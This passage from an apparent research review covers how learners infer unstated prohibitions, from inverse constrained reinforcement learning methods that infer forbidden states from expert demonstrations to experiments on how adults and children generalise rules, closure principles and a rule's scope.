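The higher threshold doesn't prevent all such errors either. With five demonstrations, there is an 18% chance that every trip takes the shortest permitted route, through B2. In that case the learner wrongly forbids B3 even with d at 0.1, because it predicted that about a third of trips would go that way. With no stopping rule, it would also forbid B4, permitting only the demonstrated route. The ban on B4 would be correct, but the learner would add it even if B4 were permitted.

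### Neural networks and the search for the smallest set

Scobee and Sastry's method needs a finite list of states and a model of how actions lead from one to another. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list with a neural network that rates each combination of state and action as allowed or forbidden. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The inverse constrained version uses an expert's behaviour to infer the constraints the expert obeyed.

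In their illustration, a lion occupies the shorter of two bridges, so the expert takes the longer one. The learner's simulator doesn't include the lion, so an agent trained only on the reward takes the short bridge. By comparing the two routes, the learner can infer that it should avoid the short bridge, but not why.

Training alternates between two steps. The program first trains an agent to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraints. It then adjusts the network to rate the expert's behavior as more acceptable and the agent's as less acceptable. Once the agent behaves like the expert, the two adjustments cancel out.

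A flexible network can overfit a few demonstrations, so Anwar and colleagues add a term that pulls its ratings towards "allowed". This is another parsimony prior, intended to favour the fewest constraints that explain the data. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the field's aim in similar terms.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers* that many different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations, and that experts don't necessarily obey the smallest one. They also note that the results depend heavily on the weight given to the preference for few constraints. Their program instead produces a varied collection of sets that fit the demonstrations, so that a person who knows the setting can choose among them. In the small grid, the collection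 could include one set that forbids B4 and one that doesn't, which would at least alert the person that B4 might be forbidden.

### Learners that forbid whatever the expert did not do

Without an effective limit on its prohibitions, a learner makes the opposite error and forbids too much. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) explain how this happens in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. Many learning programs encourage the agent to act somewhat randomly, so it has some chance of reaching every state, while the expert visits only a few. The constraint that best separates the agent's behavior from the expert's therefore forbids every state the expert never visited, including many safe ones.

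Kim and colleagues count Scobee and Sastry's method among those that tend to forbid everything the expert didn't do. Its likelihood formula does have that tendency, but the stopping rule is meant to prevent it. The published method can also be too permissive, as it was when it missed the diagonal ban.

Some researchers accept this caution deliberately. Kim and colleagues' method in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) treats any unseen behaviour as unsafe and allows the learner only mixtures of the safe behaviour it has seen. This amounts to residual prohibition. The learner doesn't need to know what the experts were trying to achieve, but it may perform very badly if a new task requires something that no expert did.

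### How varied tasks help

To remedy this, Kim and colleagues show the learner experts who pursue different goals under the same constraints. A kitchen robot shouldn't break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) had already posed the problem of learning a constraint shared across tasks. Its example was a self-driving car that must avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going.

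Varied tasks correct both kinds of error. If an expert on any task enters a state, the learner can no longer forbid it, so invented constraints disappear. Other tasks also give experts a reason to enter states that were pointless in the first task, and if the experts still avoid those states, that is evidence of a constraint. In the small grid, a learner whose only constraint is B1 would predict that 87% of trips from A4 to C4 cross B4, so it would immediately detect that none did.

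Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls but incurred a penalty for doing so, and the learner had to infer where the walls were. Each of the ten tasks had its own route from the left side of the maze to a cell in the rightmost column.

A learner trained on only one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Kim and colleagues then trained ten learners, one on each task, and combined their conclusions by averaging them or by taking the highest value for each cell. Neither method worked, because when a cell is useful for only one task, the other nine learners infer that it is forbidden, and their conclusions override that of the one learner whose data showed an expert using it. A single learner trained on the data from all ten tasks recovered most of the maze.

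How much variety the learner needs depends on what it has to get right. Kim and colleagues prove that it is guaranteed to recover the exact constraint if there are as many distinct expert policies as combinations of state and action, and if the constraint prevents every expert from earning a higher reward. Even the small grid, with 12 cells and three moves, could need up to 36 policies.

They also prove a more practical result. If tasks are drawn at random from some distribution, a learner that has seen enough of them will be nearly as safe as the experts on average over new tasks from the same distribution. The guarantee doesn't cover unfamiliar kinds of task, and because it applies only to the average, the learner can still fail seriously on a rare task. If only one trip in 10,000 runs between the top corners of the grid, the learner can do well on average without having learned about B4.

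### Errors in recent methods

Recent papers report errors in both directions. Shah and colleagues studied travellers who all avoided water, though some preferred grass and others rocks. Their program sorts the travellers into groups, estimates each group's preferences, and adds shared constraints one at a time, using the same kind of threshold as Scobee and Sastry.

Over 50 sets of demonstrations, with a threshold of 0.05, the program's average precision on forbidden cells was 0.869 and its average recall was 0.955. It therefore inferred false constraints somewhat more often than it missed real ones. The false constraints appeared in cells that no traveller had visited. They became rarer with more demonstrations and slightly more common on larger grids with the number of demonstrations held at 20. When the program assumed that all travellers had the same tastes, precision and recall were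 only slightly lower, at 0.857 and 0.935.

Shah and colleagues call the choice of threshold arguably the most critical step. If it is too high, the learner misses real walls, and if it is too low, the learner treats tiles that travellers merely dislike as walls. They tested thresholds from 0.01 to 2. By the formula above, a threshold of 2 would require a cell to lie on more than 86% of the expected paths, so the learner would find few obstacles except those on the main route.

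Missed constraints were the larger problem in the tests reported in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026). The method learns how the robot moves from safe demonstrations, then simulates small variations on the expert's actions. If the expert did as well as the constraints allowed, any variation that would have achieved a higher reward must break a constraint somewhere. The learner treats these variations as examples of forbidden behaviour, so nobody has to demonstrate unsafe behaviour.

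In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues compared the new method with an earlier one, ICSDICE, which also learns from data that may include unsafe behaviour. Routes planned with the ICSDICE constraints broke the true constraints in 14% to 21% of time steps, compared with 4% to 9% for the new method. Even a planner given the true constraints broke them in up to 6% of steps, because the robot cut across corners.

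The new method's forbidden regions also matched the real ones better, with an average overlap of 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE. However, for every method, Zhang and colleagues marked the highest-scoring 15% of positions as forbidden. The overlap therefore measures whether a method forbids the right places, but not whether it would forbid too much or too little overall.

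A simpler test, in which the learner had to infer how far back a simulated robot was allowed to go, shows whether the errors were too strict or too lenient. The true limit was −3 for both robots. ICSDICE estimated −1.23 for one, which wrongly ruled out some safe positions, and −3.99 for the other, which wrongly allowed some forbidden ones. A version of the new method designed for constraints of a known form estimated −2.98 and −2.05, so its only large error was too strict.

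Some learned constraints are too wide, and more demonstrations of the same kind can't narrow them. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, give the example of a careful driver who never hits a tree and also never lets the car go too fast to avoid one. They prove that the best driving is the same whether the constraint forbids only collisions or every state that makes a collision inevitable. The demonstrations therefore can't distinguish the two constraints, and the methods the paper analyses learn the wider one.

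For the same car, the wider constraint rules out nothing useful, but it may not suit another vehicle. It would be too strict for a car with better brakes, which could safely enter some of the forbidden states. It would be too lax for a car with worse brakes, because that car would need to slow down earlier.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the reward change as well and compare learning a separate constraint with a simpler method that adds a penalty to the reward. The simpler method needs fewer samples, but in a new environment a larger reward can outweigh the penalty for the forbidden act. A separate constraint still applies in the critical regions that the original and new environments share.

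In their analysis, the learner has grounds to penalise an act the expert avoided only if that act would have earned more reward than the expert's own choice. This keeps the learner from forbidding everything the expert didn't do, but it also means that neither method will learn a ban the expert was never tempted to break.

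## What people infer about acts the rules do not mention

Parents, teachers and signs state some rules outright, but each statement covers only a few acts. A child who hears "you can't play in the living room" still has to decide whether playing in the kitchen is allowed. Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, point out that a gap like this can leave someone who wants to obey the rules unable to act, because they can't choose an act without knowing whether it is allowed. Their situation differs from that of a donkey between two equally good piles of hay, which can pick either because both are better than starving.

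A closure rule determines whether acts the rules do not mention are allowed. Natural liberty would let the child play in the kitchen, and residual prohibition would not. Olson and colleagues chose the closure rule for the chatbot SocialBot. People have to choose their own, and the form in which they learned the rules strongly affects which one they choose.

In several experiments reported in *Unspoken Rules* (Nichols and Gaus, 2018), people who had learned only prohibitions inferred that other acts were allowed, and people who had learned only permissions inferred that other acts were forbidden. Those who had learned one rule of each kind still tended to infer that other acts were allowed (natural liberty), but less so when the act could cause harm.

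### Two rules and four barns

One of these experiments used an invented rule system, the Rules of Mice. *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 80 adults and added questions about obligation. Participants read about a farm with a red, a blue, a yellow and a green barn, where an older mouse teaches the others the rules. The rule book has only two rules, one for the red barn and one for the yellow barn. Half the participants read that mice are allowed to visit these two barns, and the other half read that mice must not visit them. Another 40 adults read that mice must visit them.

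Everyone then rated, from 1 to 6, how permissible, how obligatory and how forbidden it would be for a mouse called Marky to visit the green barn. The table gives the average ratings.

| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Permissible | Forbidden | Obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice are allowed to visit | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| Mice must not visit | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Mice must visit | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

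The results in the first two rows are nearly opposite. Participants had no information about the green barn itself, yet two sentences about other barns made most of them confident one way or the other.

The average rating for "obligatory" stayed well below the midpoint of 3.5 whatever the rules were. So in this setting people don't infer unstated obligations, although they do infer unstated prohibitions. Obligation ratings were somewhat higher after prohibitions than after permissions, and Stegall and colleagues leave the reason open. Perhaps some participants thought that with two barns closed, Marky had to go to one of the others.

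### What an omission implies

Nichols and Gaus had predicted their results from an assumption called pedagogical sampling. The learner assumes that the teacher knows the rules and chooses what to teach to be as informative as possible, so omissions count as evidence. If the teacher lists the forbidden barns and leaves out the green one, the learner infers that it is permitted, because the teacher would otherwise have included it. If the teacher lists the permitted barns instead, the same omission implies that the green barn is forbidden.

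Some of Gaus and Nichols's participants gave this reason. One wrote that if the green barn were off limits, "there would be a rule specifying that". *Closure*, a book chapter on the same subject, argues that pedagogical sampling could also explain how people acquire the principle of natural liberty. If so, the principle need not be innate, because a child whose parents teach mostly by prohibition would have good reason to adopt it.

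A simplified calculation shows how the same omission can support opposite conclusions. Let p be the prior probability that the green barn is forbidden, and let q be the chance that the teacher would mention the barn if it belonged on the list. If the list contains prohibitions and the green barn isn't on it, then

P(forbidden | omitted) = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)]

If the list contains permissions, then

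P(forbidden | omitted) = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

A mixed list states both prohibitions and permissions. If the teacher is equally likely to mention the green barn whether it is forbidden or permitted, leaving it out is no evidence either way, and the probability stays at p.

| Prior, p | Chance of a mention, q | After prohibitions | After a mixed list | After permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
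| 50% | 90% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 50% | 10% | 47% | 50% | 53% |
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 10% | 53% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 10% | 11% |

If the teacher is thorough and the prior is even, the probability that an unmentioned act is banned is 9% after a list of prohibitions and 91% after a list of permissions. Both inferences are rational, and they differ only because of the kind of list. If the teacher would mention only one relevant barn in ten, the omission hardly changes the probability.

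Many real statements of rules are closer to the second case. A librarian who scolds a reader for eating a sandwich is reacting to the sandwich rather than listing the library's rules. A newcomer who overhears learns that sandwiches are forbidden, but has little reason to conclude that phone calls are allowed.

A learner can also estimate how common prohibitions are from whether a list names permitted or prohibited acts. Suppose a building has 100 rooms and two are off limits. A teacher who wants to be brief will name those two rather than the 98 that are open. A visitor who is told "you may use rooms 4 and 7" can therefore guess that most of the others are closed. This inference relies on the teacher's preference for a short description. It doesn't apply to the mouse experiment, where the rules name two of the four barns and either kind of list would be the same length.

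### The lean towards liberty

The effect of leaving an act out cancels out in a mixed list, so mixed teaching is the best indication in these experiments of what people assume beforehand. In one of Gaus and Nichols's experiments, 93 people learned permissions, prohibitions or one of each. The mixed group's answers differed greatly from the permission group's (t = 6.98, where t is the size of a difference relative to the noise in the data) but only a little from the prohibition group's (t = 2.05, just large enough to be statistically significant).

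A prior that favours liberty would also explain an uneven result in the same paper's first two experiments, which had 114 and 49 participants. People who had learned prohibitions inferred liberty, but the answers of people who had learned permissions did not differ significantly from chance. Similarly, in the third row of the table, a learner who gives a ban a prior of 10% is almost certain that the barn is open after learning prohibitions, but undecided after learning permissions.

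Stegall and colleagues found a much stronger inference from permissions, perhaps because they told participants that the book had only two rules, which makes an accidental omission very unlikely. If q is 99% instead of 90%, a learner with the same 10% prior gives the ban a probability of 92% after seeing permissions.

The lean towards liberty might come from a parsimony prior, since a learner who prefers fewer prohibitions will assume that an unmentioned act is allowed. But a preference for simplicity alone doesn't explain Nichols and Gaus's result about harm. A ban on a harmful act takes no more words to state than a ban on a harmless one, and each counts as one norm. People may have a higher prior for bans on harmful acts because they know that communities often forbid such acts. If so, the general lean towards liberty may also come partly from experience, because most things people think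 of doing are allowed.

This makes people less likely than a purely formal learner to miss the more serious prohibitions, but only if they recognise the harm. A newcomer to a laboratory who doesn't know that two cleaning products react dangerously will treat mixing them like any other unmentioned act.

### Why simplicity does not choose a closure rule

The two closure rules are equally simple. Written as a logic program, natural liberty is

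`permitted(X) :- not forbidden(X).`

and residual prohibition is

`forbidden(X) :- not permitted(X).`

Each has two literals, and swapping the words turns one into the other, so a learner that ranks hypotheses by length has no reason to prefer either. In the mouse experiments, which one people inferred depended mainly on the form of the teaching.

A learner could also look for the shortest description of the barns themselves, without a closure rule. It would generalise too widely, like the programs that learned a reading room's rules from only one kind of example, and would reach the opposite conclusions from people. It would treat the green barn as forbidden after seeing two forbidden barns, and as permitted after seeing two permitted ones.

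The logic learner treats the two barns as examples of a wider ban, while people treat the two rules as a complete list. People have good reason to do so when a helpful teacher wrote the list, because a teacher who wanted to forbid all the barns could have written one rule instead of two. The size principle also supports the narrower reading. If all four barns were forbidden and the teacher picked two at random as examples, there would be six possible pairs, so the chance of naming red and yellow would be one in six. If only those two were forbidden, the teacher would be certain to name them. The two rules therefore favour the narrower ban by 6 to 1.

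The barns differ only in colour, which gives participants little reason to group red and yellow with green. People might extend prohibitions more readily when the categories are more meaningful. For example, if a sign prohibits sandwiches and burgers, they might infer that pizza is forbidden too, even though the sign lists only prohibitions.

### Adults and children after obligations

Obligations are a weaker guide to which closure rule applies than prohibitions or permissions are. If mice must visit the red and yellow barns, that implies they may visit those barns, but not whether they may visit the green one. A teacher listing duties has no special reason to mention whether the green barn is forbidden or allowed.

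Adults leaned weakly towards liberty here. Their average rating for "permissible", 4.02, was not significantly above the midpoint, but their average for "forbidden", 2.68, was significantly below it. They also disagreed with one another. The ratings for "permissible" had a standard deviation of 2.27, close to the largest possible with that average (about 2.5), so most answers must have been near one end of the scale or the other. If everyone had answered either 1 or 6, about 60% would have considered the visit fully permissible and 40% not permissible at all.

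Stegall and colleagues also tested 103 children aged four to six, using "okay", "not okay" and "have to" in place of the formal terms. Each child heard two rules of one kind, then said whether it was okay for Marky to go into the green barn and whether Marky had to.

| Rules the children heard | Okay to enter the green barn | Not okay |
|---|---|---|
| Okay to enter red and yellow | 11 of 34 | 23 of 34 |
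| Not okay to enter red and yellow | 25 of 35 | 10 of 35 |
| Have to enter red and yellow | 10 of 33 | 23 of 33 |

After permissions and prohibitions, the children mostly answered as adults did, though the result for permissions fell just short of statistical significance. After obligations, most of them judged the green barn off limits, whereas adults tended to think it was allowed. The children didn't usually infer a new obligation in any condition.

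Stegall and colleagues connect the children's caution with earlier findings that young children enforce norms strictly, infer a norm from seeing a single act, and confuse what people ought to do with what they can do. The wording may also have contributed, since a child might hear "mice have to go into the red barn" as an instruction about where a mouse should be, which would rule out the green barn. Stegall and colleagues also don't mention telling the children, as they told the adults, that there were only two rules. Children who thought there might be more would have had less reason to assume that the green barn was allowed.

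Within the prohibition group, older children were more likely than younger ones to say that Marky could enter. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), with 115 adults and 120 children, puts the change at about age five. Before then, children who had learned prohibitions still gave restrictive answers about other acts. Stegall and colleagues were still collecting data and had planned for 120 children, so the 2026 paper is probably the completed version of their project and shouldn't count as an independent replication. Their experiment with adults did replicate the earlier results for permissions and prohibitions in a new sample, though Nichols was an author of both papers.

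If the finding about younger children holds up, the youngest children in these experiments are more likely to invent a prohibition than to miss one, even when the form of the teaching favours liberty. That would mean people don't begin by assuming natural liberty and then learn restrictions as exceptions.

The pattern in adults may also depend on culture. Stegall and colleagues suggest that because American adults value autonomy, they take a list of duties to mean that they are free to do anything else once they have met those duties. In societies with many strictly observed norms, adults might take the list as limiting what else they may do, as the children did. Stegall and colleagues did not test this.

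### When the list is incomplete

The Rules of Mice are complete by design, but real rule books usually leave out norms that their authors took for granted. A reader who applies natural liberty to such a book will miss those norms. Gaus and Nichols, who defend natural liberty because they think it helps a changing society explore new possibilities, give an example from cricket. In February 1981, New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball of a match to tie with Australia, which meant hitting the ball over the boundary without a bounce. The Australian captain, Greg Chappell, told the bowler, his brother Trevor, to roll the ball along the ground, which made such a hit impossible. Officials held that the written rules allowed this, but it broke an unwritten rule that players were expected to know, and the resulting uproar eventually involved the Australian prime minister.

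Permissions can mislead in the other direction, by making unmentioned acts seem forbidden, if the speaker didn't mean to list everything that is allowed. Suppose a visitor asks whether laptops are allowed in the reading room, and the librarian answers, "You may use a laptop." Someone who overhears only the answer might wonder whether tablets are forbidden. But the librarian mentioned laptops because the visitor asked about them, so the omission of tablets isn't evidence of a ban.

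## How people infer a rule and its scope from examples

People encounter rules more often through single cases than through signs or rule books that state them. For example, a parent lifts a child off a table, or a colleague objects when someone takes a particular mug. The learner then has to work out whether there is a rule, which acts it covers and who it applies to. If people just preferred the simplest hypothesis, they would be slow to conclude that a rule exists, and would then assume it was broader than it is. Experiments largely contradict the first prediction but give some support to the second.

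### Short rules are easier to learn

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, tested how the length of a rule affects learning. The 215 participants saw drawings of amoebas that differed in the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei. In each round, they saw every example of a new species above every non-example for 10 to 20 seconds, then sorted the same amoebas one at a time.

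Feldman measured a rule's complexity by the length of its shortest equivalent formula, counting every mention of a feature. For example, "large and shaded, or large and unshaded" reduces to "large", which has length 1, while "large and shaded, or small and unshaded" can't be shortened and has length 4. Across 41 types of rule, participants made more mistakes as the shortest formula got longer. Earlier researchers had ranked six of these types by difficulty, and their formula lengths (1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10) match that ranking exactly.

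Participants also did better when the smaller set of amoebas was labelled "examples", although a set and its complement have formulas of the same length. Formula length and labelling together explained about half the variation in performance. If the labelling effect carries over to norms, people should find it easier to learn that two acts out of eight are forbidden than that the other six are permitted.

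These participants saw every amoeba with its label, so the task tested how well they learned a rule, not which rule they would guess from a few examples. Goodman and colleagues' Bayesian model makes predictions about such guesses, using a prior that penalises every extra symbol in a rule. They found that these predictions agreed well with how people extended a concept to new objects, both on average and person by person.

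The model also explains how people can think in exact rules and still give graded judgements. Goodman and colleagues point out that a learner who has seen few examples spreads its belief over several rules. Someone who has seen a librarian object to a sandwich might therefore be sure that burgers are banned, fairly sure about apples and unsure about tea.

People keep a preference for simplicity even when it makes them less accurate. In an online experiment, about 200 people saw ten scattered dots and two shapes, and judged which shape had produced the dots. In one version, the shapes were a single point and a line. The best strategy is to favour the point somewhat, because a line could have produced dots in many places, which makes dots in any one place less probable. Participants favoured the point nearly five times as strongly as they should have. Another 200 or so people only had to choose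 the shape closer to the centre of the dots, so any preference for the simpler shape was a mistake. Their preference was about half as strong as the first group's but still clear, whereas neural networks trained on the same task had almost none.

In that experiment, a hypothesis counts as complex if it could fit many different observations, even if it can be stated briefly. By this standard, "no rule" can be the complex hypothesis, because if people may do as they like and a newcomer doesn't know what they like, almost any behaviour fits.

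Suppose the newcomer watches nine people in a library's reading room, and none of them eats. The newcomer assumes that, without a rule, every rate of eating from 0% to 100% is equally likely. All nine would then abstain with probability one in ten if there were no rule, and with certainty if there were a rule that everyone obeyed, so the observation raises the odds of a rule tenfold. A preference against flexible hypotheses therefore favours the prohibition, while a preference for short ones counts against it. The tenfold increase depends on the assumption about rates, which would be badly wrong for an act as rare as playing the trombone.

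### A norm from a single act

Three-year-olds readily infer norms that nobody has taught them. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) showed children an adult's action with no verbal or behavioural sign that a norm applied to it. The children still inferred one and enforced it when other people "broke" it. The researchers call children of this age "promiscuous normativists".

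In earlier experiments, adults introduced a new act with phrases such as "this is the way it goes" and behaved as if they were teaching something important. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, removed these cues, and children still took the act as the right way to do it. According to Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences*, children sometimes treat almost any confident, intentional act with a new object as normative. Signs of teaching affect how strongly they rely on this inference.

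A single act is poor evidence that a norm exists. Suppose a new object has ten possible uses, and the child has no idea which one a norm would require. The adult then has a one-in-ten chance of showing any particular use, whether following a norm or choosing freely. From seeing it, the child can learn what a norm would require, but not whether one exists. (A second adult doing the same thing would raise the odds of a norm tenfold.) So unless the children picked up a cue that the researchers had tried to remove, they must have expected a norm before they saw anything.

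Such an expectation could come from experience with objects and words. *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms* (Schmidt and Rakoczy, 2023) reviews evidence that infants around their first birthday expect different people to use an object or a word in the same way, but don't expect them to share tastes. The infants may only be predicting what people will do, not judging what they should do. Still, most objects in a child's life have a customary use, so a child who assumes a new one does too will usually be right.

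Children also infer prohibitions from plain descriptions. Partington and colleagues describe experiments by Roberts and colleagues that also used the Hibbles and the Glerks. Children aged 3 to 12 heard, for example, that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones, with no mention of a rule. Most said that it was "not okay" for a Glerk to eat red berries, and the younger children were especially likely to say so.

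The experiments with three-year-olds mostly measure protest, in which the child objects to or corrects someone else. Schmidt and Rakoczy consider spontaneous protest a very good sign that a child understands a norm, but they regard silence as inconclusive because the child may be shy or may not care. If they are right, protest rates probably understate how many children inferred a norm.

Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, are more sceptical. They argue that protest alone is not enough to show that a child understands norms, because children in experiments with games might be reacting to something other than the broken rule. If a child objects just because somebody did something unexpected, the experiment shows only that the child expects people to behave alike. The berry experiments avoid part of this problem by asking children directly whether an act is okay.

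If the three-year-olds did infer norms, their error is very different from the one a parsimony prior predicts. "This is how it's done" is an obligation that rules out every other way of using the object. A child who infers this norm when it doesn't exist has in effect invented a prohibition on each alternative.

### Violations and rebukes

Adults also bring expectations to a scene and revise them when they see someone break a supposed rule. Besides the story about litter, Tan and Ong told participants about Bailey, who finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray-return station and leaves the tray behind. Another diner, Casey, sees this and either asks Bailey to return the tray or says nothing. As in the litter story, participants thought a norm was less likely after the violation and more likely again if Casey objected. Their belief in the norm did not recover if Casey said nothing.

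Before they saw anyone act, many participants were certain that the norm existed. This made a rise in belief after compliance harder for Tan and Ong to detect than a fall, because someone who is already 95% sure can gain at most five percentage points. So in familiar settings, adults don't start from "no norm", and they are more at risk of abandoning a real norm than of failing to consider it. Suppose an adult who is 95% sure of a norm thinks each violation is five times as likely without the norm as with it. One unpunished violation would lower their confidence to 79%, and a second would lower it to 43%, even if they inferred nothing from onlookers' silence.

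Tan and Ong also compared several models of how people reason about norms. In the model that did best across both stories, a norm influences both what people want and what they do regardless of what they want. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.94 with participants' judgements. A model that used only desires, not norms, did just as well on the tray story (0.944 for both) but worse on the litter story (0.772 against 0.934).

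Tan and Ong suggest that the prohibition may have separated the models better because it tends to conflict with what people want. Someone who returns a tray may just like things tidy, but someone who carries crumpled paper down the street puts up with a small nuisance. Similarly, in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulated orchard, the learner got stronger evidence of a rule when agents passed up apples they wanted. But only about 50 people per story gave the final judgements, and their answers varied a good deal.

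### Doing and allowing

People often take a prohibition to cover causing an outcome but not allowing it. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that the size principle can explain this. The ways of causing an outcome are a subset of the ways of causing or allowing it. If every example of a violation is a case of causing the outcome, the narrower rule explains the examples better.

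In the experiments described in the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants learned a rule from cases in which someone's action caused a particular outcome. They extended the rule to similar cases with other actions and outcomes, but not to people who had failed to prevent the outcome. The researchers had to include such failures among the examples to teach a rule that covered them too. Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that a single violation was enough to produce the narrow reading.

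The size principle can strongly favour the narrow rule even after one example. Suppose someone opens a window in the reading room, 20 other readers leave it open, and a librarian scolds the person who opened it. If the rule only forbids opening windows, that person is the only violator. If it also forbids leaving them open, there are 21 violators, and a librarian who picked one at random would have had a 1 in 21 chance of scolding that person. The scolding therefore favours the narrow rule by 21 to 1.

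But librarians don't pick at random. One who held all 21 readers responsible would probably still start with the person who opened the window. Both rules then predict the same scolding, so it isn't evidence for either. A learner who wrongly assumes random sampling will read the rule too narrowly and leave the window open, missing part of the prohibition.

People can miss prohibitions through the way they generalise, because the examples they see push them towards a narrow reading of the rule. A preference for short rules is not the obvious cause, since "Don't open the windows" and "Keep the windows shut" are both four words long, yet only the second covers a window that someone else has opened.

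Ayars and Nichols offer a further explanation based on overhypotheses. An overhypothesis is a belief about what rules are generally like, formed from the rules a person has already learned. If most of those rules forbid producing an outcome, the person will expect the next rule to do the same. Ayars and Nichols tested whether they could change this expectation.

In the first study, participants learned either three rules against producing an outcome or three rules against allowing one. The second group was then more likely to think that a new rule forbade allowing an outcome. Another study found a stronger effect after three such rules than after one. In the last study, participants saw either laws that punished only deliberate acts or laws that also punished accidents. Those who saw laws that punished accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too.

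A simple formula shows how quickly such an expectation could form. Suppose someone has met n rules, of which k forbid allowing an outcome, and had no opinion about the proportion at the start. The probability that the next rule is of this kind is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

After one rule that forbids allowing an outcome, the probability that the next rule does too is 67%, and after three it is 80%. After three rules of the other kind, it is 20%. But adults have met far more than three rules. For someone who has already learned 100, ten of which forbid allowing an outcome, three more would raise the probability only from 10.8% to 13.3%. Since participants did respond to three rules, they may have treated the experiment's rules as a separate system with its own patterns. That would be sensible for a newcomer to a foreign community, and the first few rules they learn there could have a lasting influence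 on how they interpret the rest.

The theory has to account for wide rules as well as narrow ones. In *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, May (2023) points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. People learn that these are wrong, so they must either receive examples of omissions or have another way of widening a rule.

One such way is to think about what a rule is for. *Learning social rules* accepts that the narrow reading makes sense for arbitrary rules and even for laws, but doubts that moral rules should be read this way. People can ask what purpose a rule serves and then extend or change it to serve that purpose better, much as legislators close a loophole. A reader who knows that damp air damages the books will shut the window even if someone else opened it. Reasoning from purpose differs from both the size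 principle and a preference for short rules, and it can correct rules that are too wide or too narrow.

### Whom the rule binds

People tend to make the opposite error when they infer whom a rule applies to. Partington and colleagues tested 480 adults with their island scenario, in which roughly a third of each group wore ribbons and all four labelled violations came from one group. Participants judged whether other ribbon wearers were also breaking the rule. In a second study, 120 children aged five to eight did a similar task by video call.

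The table shows how often participants applied the rule to someone outside the group in the examples. The second column gives the rate for a learner that follows the size principle and starts by treating a rule for that group and a rule for everyone as equally likely.

| Group's share of the island | Unbiased learner | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | – |
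| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | – |

Adults applied the rule more narrowly when all the violations came from a small minority, but in every condition they applied it to outsiders more often than the unbiased learner would. Children aged seven and eight responded much like adults. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone, and did so in 66% of cases even when the examples came from a 20% minority.

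Partington and colleagues conclude that people have a prior in favour of inclusive rules. A single prior doesn't fit the adults' answers very well, however. With a 20% minority, where the examples favour the narrow rule by 625 to 1, a learner who still gave the wide rule a 28% chance would need prior odds of about 240 to 1 in its favour. With an 80% majority, prior odds of about 2.3 to 1 would be enough. (Like the comparison in the table, this treats the share of people who give an answer as a degree of belief.)

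The figures look more like a mixture of two kinds of participant. If a third of adults applied every rule to everyone and the rest behaved like the unbiased learner, the rates would be 33%, 37%, 53% and 67%, all within six points of the observed rates. Carelessness may account for some of this third, because in 8% to 17% of answers participants did not apply the rule even to the group in the examples.

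Adults also judged whether the rule applied to a visitor to the island, a purple, spiky creature. When the examples came from a 20% minority, 42% applied the rule to the visitor, but only 28% applied it to the other group on the island. Participants had seen members of the other group wearing ribbons without being told that this broke the rule, so they may have inferred that the group was allowed to wear them. They had no such evidence about the visitor. People may therefore be especially likely to apply a prohibition to strangers even when it was never meant to cover them.

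### Simplicity or an expectation of norms

Three-year-olds readily infer a norm from a single act, which is the clearest evidence against the idea that learners miss prohibitions because they prefer simple hypotheses. A simplicity prior favors "no norm", and one act can't overturn it, so the children must have separately expected norms to exist. The adults in Tan and Ong's experiment also expected norms, but their expectation was about two particular norms that they probably already knew.

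Expecting norms may help less with prohibitions that people learn only by noticing what nobody does. In these experiments, participants always see or hear about an act, violation or rebuke that draws their attention to a possible rule. A visitor who expects a temple to have rules about clothing will notice what people wear, but may never wonder whether pointing one's feet at the altar is also forbidden.

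People's tendency to infer rules that apply to everyone is harder to explain. Partington and colleagues mention two possible causes. People may have learned to expect norms to apply broadly, or they may give extra weight to the wider hypothesis once it fits the evidence, similar to a known bias for simple explanations. Simplicity could plausibly explain the tendency, because "no ribbons" is shorter than "no ribbons for Glerks".

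Young children's strong lean toward broad rules could come from their own experience. They spend their days at home and in classrooms, where many rules apply to everyone they know, or at least to every child. They would then correct this expectation as they learn about jobs, religions and other countries. Partington and colleagues note that most rules in most societies bind only some people. For example, only cashiers may take money from the till. An adult who had kept count of such rules should therefore expect narrow ones. The children's lean could equally be a preference for simple rules that they learn to overcome as they get older.

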